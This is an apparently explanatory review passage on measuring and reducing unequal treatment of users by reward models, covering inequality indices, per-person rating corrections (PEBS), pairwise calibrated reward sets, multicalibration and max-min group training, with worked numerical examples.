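Suppose a model's accuracy is 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% for four users. The six pairwise differences are 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10 points, which add up to 100, or 200 when each pair counts twice. Dividing by 2 × 16 × 75 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.083. A value of 0 means equal accuracy for everyone.

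The Atkinson index has a setting that controls how much weight the lowest values get. At the extreme setting that Gowaikar and colleagues use, it equals 1 minus the ratio of the lowest value to the mean, which is 1 − 60/75 = 0.20 here. The Kuznets ratio divides the total for the top 20% of users by the total for the bottom 20%, so it equals 1 when all users have the same value. This example has only four users, so we use the top and bottom quarters instead, which gives 90/60 = 1.5.

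The same formulas give very different results when applied to errors instead of accuracies. The table adds a second model that is 5 points more accurate for each of the four users.

| Index | First model, accuracies | First model, errors | Second model, accuracies | Second model, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 30 points | 30 points | 30 points | 30 points |
| Gini | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.078 | 0.31 |
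| Atkinson | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Kuznets | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 7.0 |

The second model is more accurate for every user, and the differences between users are the same. Its Gini coefficient is slightly lower when computed on accuracies, because the average accuracy in the denominator is higher, but clearly higher when computed on errors, because the average error is lower. The Atkinson index is most sensitive to the lowest values, which belong to the worst-served users when it is computed on accuracies and to the best-served users when it is computed on errors.

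Which model looks more equal also depends on the index. If a third model had accuracies of 80%, 80%, 80% and 50%, its Gini coefficient on accuracies would be 0.078, lower than the first model's, but its Atkinson index would be 0.31, much higher than the first model's. A developer who cares most about the worst-served person would prefer the first model. Measuring person by person removes the need to choose groups, but choosing an index still involves a value judgment.

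When each person has only a few comparisons, noise also looks like inequality. If a model's true accuracy were 75% for every user and each user had 20 test comparisons, the measured Gini coefficient would still be about 0.07, almost as high as for the four users above.

### Street views, jokes and generated images

Gowaikar and colleagues first tested the indices on street-view photographs of Montreal. They chose 22 people from diverse backgrounds, who made 19,990 comparisons on 35 criteria, such as how inviting a place looked. The researchers tried a different loss, a model with a learned representation of each user, and three ways of rescaling people's scores before training.

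None of these made a clear difference. Accuracy was between 50% and 52% in every version, and the largest gap between users was 7 to 8 points. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate and, with roughly 900 comparisons per person, would produce a typical gap of about 6 points, or more if the test used only some of the comparisons. The models therefore look fair mainly because they had learned almost nothing about any user's preferences.

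The Kuznets ratio for this data, about 1.4, is too high to be a ratio of average accuracies. The mean is 51% and the largest gap is 7 points, so the best-served user's accuracy could be at most about 1.15 times the worst-served user's. One possible explanation is that 20% of 22 people is 4.4, so the calculation may have compared the total for five people with the total for four. That would give a ratio of 1.25 even if everyone had the same accuracy.

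The second test used ratings of 100 jokes. Gowaikar and colleagues selected 1,000 users who had rated every joke and whose ratings were as diverse as possible, so inequality is probably higher than it would be in a random sample. They trained a model to predict one score per joke for everyone and calculated the indices from each user's mean squared error.

| Rescaling method | Average error | Largest gap | Gini | Kuznets |
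|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normalisation | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 4.8 |
| Each user's scores stretched to the same range | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 4.8 |
| Mehestan | 0.89 | 2.19 | 0.10 | 2.8 |

Mehestan scaling adjusts each person's scores by comparing them with everyone else's. It lowered the Gini coefficient and the Kuznets ratio, two measures of inequality, but more than tripled the average error and almost tripled the largest gap. Judging by the Atkinson index, the best-served user's error rose from about 0.01 to 0.29, higher than the average user's error under either of the other two methods.

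The errors may not be fully comparable, though, because they are measured on the rescaled ratings. Stretching every rating and prediction by a factor of 1.8 would by itself raise the average error from 0.27 to almost 0.9 without making the model worse. Mehestan scaling also stretches different people's ratings by different amounts, so the indices could fall without any change in how well the model predicts which jokes each person likes.

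Gowaikar and colleagues also see a trade-off between performance and equality during training on the jokes, since the average error fell while the Gini coefficient rose. Part of that rise is arithmetic, as in the four-user example, because a lower average error raises the coefficient even if the differences between users stay the same. But the worst-served user's error also rose, so some of the trade-off is real.

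Accuracy and equality between users can improve together. Zhao and colleagues report that, on PersonalLLM's simulated users, PAFO had an overall accuracy of 89%, compared with 83% for a standard reward model, and reduced the Gini coefficient of user accuracy from 0.102 to 0.070. Even if PAFO were equally accurate for every user, the noise from testing each one on 20 comparisons would produce a Gini coefficient of about 0.045.

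These Gini coefficients probably aren't comparable with those of Gowaikar and colleagues. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the coefficient is about 0.53 times the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, which is typical. In all three of Gowaikar and colleagues' datasets, it is about 0.28 times that ratio, as if they had counted each pair of users once instead of twice. If they did, the first two coefficients in the jokes table should be nearly 0.3.

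The published version of Gowaikar and colleagues' paper adds Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between AI-generated images. Among users whose data was also used in training, the Kuznets ratio was 8.1 for all users but 2.4 for those with more than 20 test comparisons. Much of the apparent inequality therefore came from users with 20 or fewer.

Some inequality remains after allowing for noise. Among users with more than 20 comparisons, the standard deviation of accuracy was 18 points (a variance of about 341). Sampling noise would account for at most about 108 of that variance, so subtracting it, as Lum and colleagues recommend for groups, leaves more than two-thirds. This could be an overestimate if the model's errors cluster, for example because a user made many comparisons for the same prompt. For the worst-served of these users, the model was only about 3% accurate. Chance can't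 explain that, so this person may have had consistently opposite tastes or misread the instructions.

### A slope and an offset for each person

Measuring inequality doesn't reduce it. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects a reward model's predictions separately for each person. The method deals with one specific difference between people, which is how they use a rating scale. One person may give most answers between 70 and 90 out of 100, while another uses the whole range. PEBS describes each person with a straight line:

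predicted rating = slope × reward + offset.

It works in three steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences.
2. Fit a slope and an offset for each person, using some of their ratings.
3. Pull both numbers toward the population average, with the partial pooling formula used earlier for small intersections. People with few ratings move the most.

Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM participants. The error in the table is the root mean squared error, in points out of 100, on ratings held back from the fitting.

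| Method | Error | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines pulled toward the average (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from learning how generous each person's ratings are. Correcting for this alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and a similar correction helped even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the answers. The full method's improvement shrank to 5.88% when the test ratings came from a conversation not used for fitting. On that stricter test, P-GenRM, which sorts participants into learned persona groups, reduced the error by 8.13%, so using groups worked better than avoiding them, at least on this measure.

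PEBS almost never changes which of two answers ranks higher. Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1. The predicted ratings are 70 and 60 for a person with a slope of 10 and an offset of 50, and 86 and 83 for a person with a slope of 3 and an offset of 80, so the first answer ranks higher for both. Only a negative slope could reverse the order, and just one participant had one, so accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with or without PEBS.

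PEBS therefore leaves accuracy gaps between groups essentially unchanged, however an auditor defines the groups. If someone prefers long answers and the reward model scores short ones higher, PEBS may learn that this person gives low ratings, but it will keep predicting the wrong choice.

It can still improve the predicted choice probabilities, because a steeper slope implies a stronger preference. Raj reports that the loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7% on average but hardly changed for the median pair, and attributes the gain to a minority of people with unusual offsets. But an offset adds the same amount to both answers' scores and cancels out when they are compared, so the slopes are a more likely explanation.

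Raj also tested whether demographic groups could replace these individual corrections by comparing slopes and offsets across age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. After correction for multiple tests, only gender differences in offset remained significant, and they explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. For two groups of equal size, that would be an average difference of about 3 points out of 100.

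This is good evidence that demographics are a weak predictor of how generously an individual uses a rating scale. It is much weaker evidence about whether a reward model serves demographic groups equally well, because two groups could use the scale in the same way and want completely different answers.

Individual correction also leaves some people worse off. PEBS reduced the error for 72% of participants and increased it for 28%, although some of those increases may be noise. It did worse than using one line for everyone when each person had about three ratings, and better from five ratings onward. As with small intersections, partial pooling works worst for unusual people with little data. Raj recommends auditing minority raters separately where such people matter, which would require someone to decide who counts as a minority.

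### A small set of reward functions

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose a method that requires only the share of annotators who preferred each answer, not their groups or individual identities. They argue that fixed groups fit people poorly because preferences depend on context. Someone may agree with one set of people about humour and with another about medical advice.

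They replace the single reward model with a set of reward functions, each with a weight. Each function votes for the answer it scores higher. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of votes for an answer equals the share of people who prefer it. Since an exact match is rarely possible, they allow an average error of ε:

average over pairs of (share of votes − share of people)² ≤ ε.

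In the opening example, eight of ten people preferred a short answer. Two functions with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 could match that split exactly. A single function would predict that all ten people preferred the short answer, for an error of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions required depends on the permitted error but not on the number of people. This is because the functions can come from a random sample of people. If 25 people each supplied one, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4 × 25) = 0.01, whether the population was a thousand or a billion. However, finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even with a single prompt and exact knowledge of everyone's preferences, so no fast algorithm can always do it unless P = NP.

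They also prove that a developer can remove extreme functions from a well-calibrated set and keep it nearly calibrated. They measure how extreme a function is by how often it disagrees with a random person, which is 1 minus a support rate. Removing extreme functions could filter out harmful views, but also rare, harmless preferences, such as wanting every answer in verse.

In practice, they trained one reward model at a time, each to correct the error left by the earlier ones. They tested this on four datasets, three with human annotators and one based on PersonalLLM. Sets of two to four models had a lower error than the best possible single function, and the improvement tapered off at about six models.

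That comparison is somewhat unfair to single models, because it counts only which answer a model ranks first. A standard reward model can also match an 80–20 split by predicting a probability of 80%. The main advantage of a set is that a developer can train a separate policy on each function and let users choose among them, or show them several answers.

A developer can also pick one of the policies at random for each request. In the example, people who like short answers would then get one 80% of the time, and those who like long answers would get one 20% of the time. That narrows the gap between them from 100 points to 60, but the average chance of getting the preferred answer falls from 80% to 68%.

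A calibrated set may not contain a policy that suits anyone. Suppose half of the people want short explanations and formal emails, and the other half want long explanations and casual emails. A set could match the 50–50 split on both questions with one function that favours short explanations and casual emails and another that favours long explanations and formal emails. Yet each function would agree with each person on only one of the two questions. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that data on pairs alone can't reveal the true combinations of preferences.

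Calibration is also harder to measure with few annotators per pair. If 80% of a population prefers an answer and four random people judge it, even a perfectly calibrated set has an expected measured error of 0.8 × 0.2/4 = 0.04, the same as the true error of the single function in the example.

### What individual measures leave out

By design, an inequality index stays the same when two people swap results, so it doesn't show who is badly served. Speicher and colleagues call this property anonymity. Among the 400 users in the earlier example, 240 have an accuracy of 95% and 160 have 45%, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.16. The coefficient would be the same whether the 160 all lived in the south or had nothing in common. A developer might collect more data from southerners in the first case, but that would do little good in the second.

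Even when someone supplies the groups, the Gini coefficient doesn't split exactly into inequality between and within them, as variance does.

It is also harder to show that a disadvantage is systematic when it affects one person. If a model seems to serve young southerners badly, an auditor can test it again on a hundred new ones, but for a single user the auditor can only ask for more comparisons. These may rule out bad luck, but they won't show whether the model would fail other people for the same reason. Pairwise calibration provides even less information about individuals, because nobody can calculate a person's accuracy without identifiers.

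Few users know how accurately a reward model predicts their choices. A user who found out that it predicts theirs poorly would have no obvious group to complain with, just as a member of an unnamed cluster would not.

An auditor can recover some of this information by keeping the list of user accuracies and checking whether low values are more common among people with particular traits. Raj's test of six demographic features is a similar check for slopes and offsets. But the auditor must then choose the traits and where to divide them, as in any other demographic audit.

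## Calibrated predictions for every group at once

A reward model's predicted probabilities can be right for the population as a whole and wrong for every group in it. Multicalibration requires them to be right for each group in a family of overlapping groups, and a simple algorithm can often achieve this. It works best for groups of prompts or answers. For groups of people, the predictor usually needs information about the person who is choosing.

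### What multicalibration requires

A predictor is calibrated if, among the comparisons where it gives answer A a 70% chance, people choose A 70% of the time. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, define multicalibration as calibration within every group of a chosen family. For every group g and every prediction level v,

|v − share choosing A among members of g with prediction v| ≤ α,

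where α is the tolerance. The definition ignores a small part of each group, at most a fraction α of it. Groups may overlap, so one woman's choice can count towards the results for women, for people over 60 and for women over 60.

Checking each prediction level separately is stricter than checking a group's average. Suppose everyone in a group has a 50% chance of choosing A, but a model predicts 100% for half of them and 0% for the rest. The average prediction is right, although every prediction is off by 50 percentage points.

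A model can be calibrated for a group as a whole but not for the subgroups within it. If half of a group always chooses A and the other half never does, a prediction of 50% for everyone is calibrated for the group. Adding the two halves to the family of groups would require the model to predict differently for each.

### Find an error, correct it, repeat

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues works as follows:

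1. Start by predicting 50% for every comparison.
2. Look for a group and a prediction level where the average prediction differs from people's actual choices by more than the tolerance, ignoring combinations with very few comparisons.
3. Shift all predictions for that group and level by the difference.
4. Repeat the last two steps until no such error is left.

Suppose young northerners choose the short answer 80% of the time, young southerners 60%, old northerners 40% and old southerners 20%. All four combinations are equally common, and the family contains only young people, old people, northerners and southerners. The last column shows the average squared distance from the true probabilities, in squared percentage points.

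| Correction | Young, north | Young, south | Old, north | Old, south | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 500 |
| Young people at 50% | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 300 |
| Old people at 50% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 100 |
| Northerners at 70% | 80% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 75 |
| Southerners at 70% | 80% | 60% | 30% | 30% | 50 |
| Northerners at 30% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 25 |
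| Southerners at 30% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0 |

The third correction applies to northerners with a prediction of 70%. These are exactly the young northerners, although no group in the family combines age and region.

But if preferences cancelled out across age and region, as accuracy did among the 400 users, the algorithm would stop immediately with every prediction wrong. The family of groups would have to include combinations of age and region for the algorithm to correct these errors.

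The process must end because each correction lowers the squared error. Shifting a share s of the comparisons by their true average error of d points lowers it by s × d². The first correction in the table lowers it by 0.5 × 20² = 200. If predictions start at 50%, the squared error is at most 2,500, and it can't fall below zero. If every correction covers at least 1% of comparisons and shifts them by at least 5 points, each one lowers the squared error by at least 0.01 × 5² = 0.25, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections.

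By the same argument, multicalibration reduces accuracy very little. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can apply it to any existing model without raising the squared error by more than a small multiple of the tolerance. Equalising false positive rates through the game between a learner and an auditor, by contrast, reduced accuracy. With either method, though, finding a group with an error in a very large family of groups is as hard as it is in a subgroup audit.

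### Two groups that want different answers

Suppose there are as many young users as old ones, and 80% of the young but 20% of the old prefer answer A. A prediction of 50% is calibrated overall, but it is 30 points too low for young users and 30 points too high for old ones. Raising it would reduce the error for young users but increase it for old ones. A predictor whose only inputs are the prompt and the two answers gives both groups the same prediction, so it can't be calibrated for both.

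In *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023) study this situation in general and point out that a fully multicalibrated predictor may not exist when the predictor can't see what defines the groups. Choosing the predictor with the smallest violation instead can favor worse predictions. Their measure multiplies a group's error at each prediction level by the share of all comparisons that fall there. Predicting 50% for everyone gives a violation of 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. Picking 40%, 50% or 60% at random for each comparison lowers the largest violation to 0.5 × 1/3 × 0.40, or about 0.07, even though the predictions are slightly worse. They therefore propose a weaker standard that doesn't reward this kind of randomizing.

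A predictor that ignores the person can also pass the test by accident. In preference data, "answer A" often means the answer shown first. If the order is random, young and old users will both choose A half the time. A model that always predicts 50% is then calibrated for both groups, and for any other group of people, but useless. To avoid this, an auditor can give A a fixed meaning, such as the shorter answer.

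If the predictor is given each user's age group, it can predict 80% for the young and 20% for the old. Past choices can sometimes replace the age group. Suppose the predictor is instead given one past choice by each user between two similar answers. If people never change their minds, that choice predicts the next perfectly, so the predictions are calibrated in both age groups.

Suppose instead that every young user has an 80% chance of choosing A each time, and every old user a 20% chance. Someone who chose A before will choose it again with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A young user who chose B gets a prediction of 32%, although the true figure is 80%. The model would need a longer history to predict that user's choices accurately.

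Li, Song and colleagues (2026) separate these two cases mathematically in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*. They assume that each person holds one of several beliefs and that a group label only indicates which beliefs are likely. The loss from giving everyone the same prediction then has two parts: one that can be removed using group labels and one that can be removed only by knowing each person's belief. In the example, the average log loss is 0.69 when the model predicts 50% for everyone and 0.50 when it uses their age group. Knowing people's beliefs would remove the remaining 0.50 if they never change their minds, but nothing would remove it if everyone in an age group is equally undecided. The model is equally well calibrated by age group in both cases.

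### Groups of texts on language models

Grouping prompts or answers avoids the problem because the predictor's input includes whatever puts a text in a group. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tests toxicity predictions on 447,998 online comments in 13 groups, including some defined by religion and race. But these groups are based on whom a comment mentions rather than who judged it.

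The main applications to language models also concern texts. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) aims to estimate how likely a chatbot's answer is to be correct. A score that is calibrated overall might be too high for answers about academic citations and too low for answers about state capitals. The paper forms groups by clustering similar prompts and by having the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. It reports better calibration and accuracy than existing methods on several question-answering datasets.

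Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, show that calibrating by prompt topic alone can hide large errors. A predictor calibrated by topic gave 87 of the model Qwen3-8B's answers about computer security a 70% to 80% chance of being correct. Its mean prediction was 76%, close to the actual accuracy of 75%. However, accuracy was 50% when the model's written reasoning presented several answers as plausible and 91% when it didn't. These errors cancel out, as they do between young and old users, but here the predictor can use the written reasoning to correct them.

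Groups can also be based on the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Compared with using topics alone, adding these groups reduced the squared error on new answers by 4.5% to 15.0% across four sets of questions.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) is closer to preference learning. It corrects a language model that judges which of two answers a person would prefer. Such judges can favour an answer because of its position, its length or the family of models that wrote it. The study used five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons. The correction method, CallM, received the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. It was not given labels showing which answer was longer, came first or came from the judge's own model family.

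CallM's median reduction in calibration error was 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best results from existing methods for reducing bias were 36%, 22% and 31%. Most of those methods don't learn from people's choices, which gives CallM an advantage, but CallM also beat general calibration methods that do. Specifying the groups reduced the error for length by about another third. The judge's accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

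None of these groups depends on who made the choice. CallM trains the judge to match people's pooled choices, so it can reproduce the majority's preferences more closely. The paper warns that a lower error within groups doesn't guarantee fairness.

### Tests with groups of annotators

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, apply the idea to groups of people. One of their tests uses safety ratings from the larger DICES set, with 14 groups based on annotators' gender, race, age and location. Another uses DIVE, a set of safety ratings of AI-generated images, with 10 groups based on age, gender and ethnicity. Their model, MC-STL, learns a vector for each group and adds the average of an annotator's group vectors to the representation of the text. It therefore needs the annotator's group memberships as input.

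Another test of MC-STL uses HH-RLHF, a large dataset of choices between chatbot answers. The groups are based on human values that other researchers had assigned to each pair of answers, so they describe the comparison, not the annotator. Each group gets its own temperature, a number that divides the difference between the two answers' scores. At a temperature of 2, an answer with a one-point lead has a predicted 62% chance of being chosen, compared with 73% at a temperature of 1.

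Calibration is measured by fitting a straight line in each group that relates predicted to actual frequencies. Perfect calibration would give a slope of 1 and an offset of 0. The table shows the average slope and offset across groups.

| Method | DICES: slope, offset | DIVE: slope, offset | HH-RLHF: slope, offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels only | 0.74, 0.09 | 0.44, 0.21 | 1.13, −0.07 |
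| Group description added to the input | 1.07, −0.01 | 1.17, 0.12 | 1.20, 0.08 |
| Separate output layer per group | 0.93, 0.02 | 0.78, 0.04 | 0.96, 0.02 |
| MC-STL | 1.02, 0.02 | 1.06, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 |

On DICES, most of the improvement comes from giving the model any group information at all. At a prediction of 50%, the average line for MC-STL is off by 3 points, and the line for the model that is just given a group description is off by 2.5. MC-STL has a clearer advantage on DIVE.

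These test results are not guarantees. On the safety ratings, MC-STL's training penalises differences between a group's predicted and actual distribution of ratings, but doesn't check each prediction level. On HH-RLHF, the training omits that penalty. With only 14 groups, the DICES test can't cover most combinations of four attributes, so it provides little evidence about groups such as older South Asian women. There still seems to be no test of multicalibration on choices between answers that groups the people who made the choices.

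Li and colleagues instead have the model predict a separate distribution of answers for each group from the question alone. The model lists the beliefs people might hold, how common each is, which groups tend to hold it and how people who hold it would answer. On OpinionQA, the average divergence from the groups' real answers was 0.024, compared with 0.043 for the best existing method, where 0 means identical distributions. For the worst-served group, the figures were 0.028 and 0.046.

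Group labels helped existing methods less on DICES. Of these methods, ordinary fine-tuning without labels did best for the worst-served group, with a divergence of 0.098. Existing methods trained with labels had divergences between 0.126 and 0.147, perhaps because few annotators from each group had rated each conversation. The new method reached 0.078. A chatbot with such predictions would still need to know a user's group to pick the right prediction.

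### What calibrated predictions leave open

A perfectly calibrated model can still be much more accurate for one group than for another. If 80% of one group and 55% of another prefer A, a model given only each person's group can predict both figures exactly. When it then picks A as the likelier choice for everyone, it is correct for 80% of the first group and 55% of the second.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this kind of inequality with the example of a weather forecast. A year in advance, a forecaster gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts were excellent, but the mayor of the rainy city could complain that its sunny days got much worse forecasts than the other city's. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues see no discrimination here, because nobody could have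 known in advance which days would be sunny. They accept that a developer may still want to equalise error rates to make up for past disadvantage.

The analogy is weaker for preferences, because a developer can often learn more about a person than a forecaster can about a day next year. If the group split 55–45 consists of people with firm but different tastes, the gap is a reason to collect more of their choices, but more data won't help much if most of them are undecided.

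Calibration also doesn't determine whose preference should prevail when a single policy must serve several groups, such as when a chatbot must give young and old users the same answer.

The calibration guarantee doesn't cover groups outside the family. The 400 users include 100 young southerners, of whom 30 are mainstream users and 70 are dissenters. If mainstream users always chose A and dissenters never did, a prediction of 30% would be calibrated for young southerners, but 70 percentage points too low for the mainstream users and 30 too high for the dissenters. The pairwise calibration of Halpern and colleagues doesn't require choosing a family, but it matches only the overall split and doesn't identify the dissenters.

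Calibrating on one set of groups sometimes improves calibration on others. Fedorova and colleagues found that calibrating only on properties of the reasoning also improved calibration across topics. Parappan and Henao trained a model on groups with similar written reasons for their moral judgments, then tested it on groups based on a standard list of ten human values. It was well calibrated for the common values but not for the rare ones.

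### How much data each group needs

The algorithm has to estimate people's choices separately for each group and prediction level. If the true rate is 80%, estimating it with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points takes 256 independent comparisons. With ten equally common levels, a group needs 2,560 comparisons. If the group supplies 1% of the data, the whole dataset needs 256,000. PRISM has 57,900, so such a group would have about 58 comparisons per level, from roughly 15 people whose choices aren't independent.

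Adding groups of a similar size takes much less extra data than adding small ones. In the bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove, going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the amount of data that is sure to be enough. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies that amount by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45.

Some definitions need less data because they allow larger errors in small groups. The table shows how far off the predictions can be under three conditions that Haghtalab and colleagues discuss. It assumes a tolerance of 1 point for each condition and the same prediction for everyone in the group.

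| Group's share of the data | Error weighted by share | Error weighted by square root of share | Error within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| 4% | 25 points | 5 points | 1 point |
| 1% | 100 points | 10 points | 1 point |

The first condition gives small groups less weight, as the condition for subgroup audits does. The second requires only moderately more data. For the third, Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the developer can collect data from each group directly, and the total amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups.

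Offering people more than two answers can also increase the amount of data needed. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) concludes that multicalibration is impractical with more than a few possible outcomes, because the data needed grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Haghtalab and colleagues later found methods for which it grows only roughly in proportion to that number, although their definition allows larger errors at prediction levels that the model rarely uses.

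Small samples also make the algorithm correct errors that aren't there. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this risk by checking wider ranges, such as all predictions up to 70% instead of only those at 70%. Reusing the same data for every correction adds to the risk, since each correction changes which comparisons the algorithm checks next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit what the algorithm can learn from the sample. It submits its current average for a group and level, and receives a slightly noisy correction only if that average is clearly wrong.

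## How the grouping steers fairness training

Even with calibrated predictions, a developer still has to decide which group's preferences a shared chatbot should follow. Most training methods designed to make this choice fairly need a list of groups in advance. Changing the list can produce a different chatbot, even with the same method and data.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues serve whichever group is worst off. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains one reward model per group, and finds the groups by clustering if nobody knows them. Gopinadh and colleagues stop at that point, but MaxMin-RLHF goes on to look for the policy that maximises

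the lowest value, over all groups, of (the group's average reward − β × distance from the starting model).

During training, the algorithm repeatedly finds the group with the lowest score under the current policy, then adjusts the policy towards that group's reward model.

The method responds to the earlier proof that a single reward model, which learns the average preference, can't suit a distinctive group. Suppose 20% of annotators belong to a group that picks the long answer 90% of the time, and everyone else picks it 20% of the time. The pooled rate is 34%, which is 56 points too low for the minority. That error is the other annotators' share (0.8) times the difference between the groups (70 points). The general result has the same form:

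distance between the shared reward model and group u's own ≥ ε × (1 − u's share) / (4D).

D limits how large the numbers describing an answer can be, and ε measures how distinctive u's preferences are. ε is the distance from u's preferences to those of some other group j, minus the distance from j to the next most distant group. A similar bound, which rises as β falls, applies to the alignment gap.

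The bound depends on the grouping. If a developer splits u into two halves with identical preferences, the two halves are equally far from j. Then ε is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, even though the shared model serves these people as badly as before.

In the film review experiment, 20% of the simulated annotators wanted brevity, but the single reward model had not reflected their preference. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the majority didn't care about length, so short reviews didn't conflict with their preferences.

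In a larger experiment with Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, GPT-4 imitated annotators from two groups with different tastes. The table shows the accuracy of a single reward model as one group came to outnumber the other. The last column weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
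| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would see almost no difference between the first row and the last.

Chakraborty and colleagues then compared policies on three pairs of groups, with GPT-4 as the judge. MaxMin-RLHF beat the original model 54% to 60% of the time for all six groups. A policy trained with a single reward model, on data where the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, won only 45% to 46% of the time for the minority. However, MaxMin-RLHF seems to have used equal numbers of annotators from both groups. When the single reward model's data was also balanced, MaxMin-RLHF led by only 3 points on average, and with 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that unbalanced data hurts minorities than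 that the max-min rule helps them.

### Moving a boundary

Suppose a chatbot must give 100 users answers of the same length. The table shows how satisfied each age group would be, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Answers | Under 30 (50 people) | 30 to 59 (30 people) | 60 or over (20 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Medium | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Long | 3 | 7 | 9 |

The max-min rule chooses the length with the highest score for the worst-off group. Three ways of dividing the same people by age lead to three different choices:

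| Groups | Worst-off group's score: short | Medium | Long | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30; 30 or over | 5.6 | 5.0 | 3.0 | Short |
| Under 60; 60 or over | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | Long |
| All three separately | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | Medium |

People aged 30 to 59 give high ratings, so they raise the average of any group that includes them. Grouping them with the oldest users makes short answers look acceptable for that group, even though the oldest users rate short answers 2. Grouping them with the youngest users makes long answers look acceptable instead.

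If the chatbot can vary the length of its answers at random, the effect is weaker but remains. Under the max-min rule, it would then give short answers 59%, 40% and 46% of the time for the three groupings, and long answers otherwise.

Splitting a group cannot raise a policy's worst-group score, as shown earlier, but it can change who benefits. If the developer starts with two groups divided at age 60 and then splits the younger one, the chosen policy changes from long answers to medium ones. The score for people under 30 rises from 3 to 5, while the score for the oldest users falls from 9 to 4.

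### Factions and extreme groups

One objection to such rules is that a faction can gain influence if someone draws the group boundaries in its favour. Under max-min, a faction gains by being separated from people who are already content. Dividing a like-minded group into ten changes nothing, because ten identical scores have the same minimum as one. Splitting does help under a rule that gives every group equal weight. If one of two groups is split into three, its members' combined weight rises from a half to three-quarters.

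Weighting groups by size prevents this. *Projection Optimization* (2025) gives every group an explicit weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a developer sets them to the groups' shares of the population and averages the groups' scores, the group boundaries no longer affect the result. In the example, short answers win under every grouping, with an average of 7.3. But the oldest users then get the answers they like least, which is the outcome max-min was meant to prevent.

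Removing groups doesn't remove people's incentive to manipulate training either. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the effect of standard RLHF is a weighted average of the effects that each person's reported preferences would have alone. It also proves that people can manipulate this process by misreporting their preferences.

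Another objection is that one extreme group can dictate the result. If two more users formed a fourth group and rated short and medium answers 0 and long ones 1, max-min would switch from medium answers to long ones. The 50 youngest users' ratings would drop from 5 to 3 so that the two new users' ratings could rise from 0 to 1.

A developer can avoid this by minimising the largest regret, where a group's regret is the best score it could get minus the score it does get. With three groups, the largest regret is 7 for short answers, 5 for medium and 6 for long, so the developer chooses medium. Adding the two hard-to-please users doesn't change this choice, because their regret is never more than 1. Chakraborty and colleagues' alignment gap is also a regret, although their method trains on the lowest reward.

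Regret also avoids a problem with comparing rewards across groups. Predicted choices depend only on differences between scores, so adding 4 to all of the oldest users' scores would fit their choices equally well. This shift would make max-min select short answers, but it would leave every regret unchanged. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge this ambiguity in *SharedRep-RLHF* and deal with it by restricting the form that rewards can take.

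Training losses need a similar correction. Group Robust Preference Optimization, a method described in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), minimises the largest loss of any group. When the model knows only a user's group, its average log loss can't fall below 0.69 for a group whose choices are split 50–50, but can reach 0.33 for a group split 90–10. Training may therefore concentrate on the evenly split group even when there is nothing left to learn about it. Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss from its actual loss would fix this.

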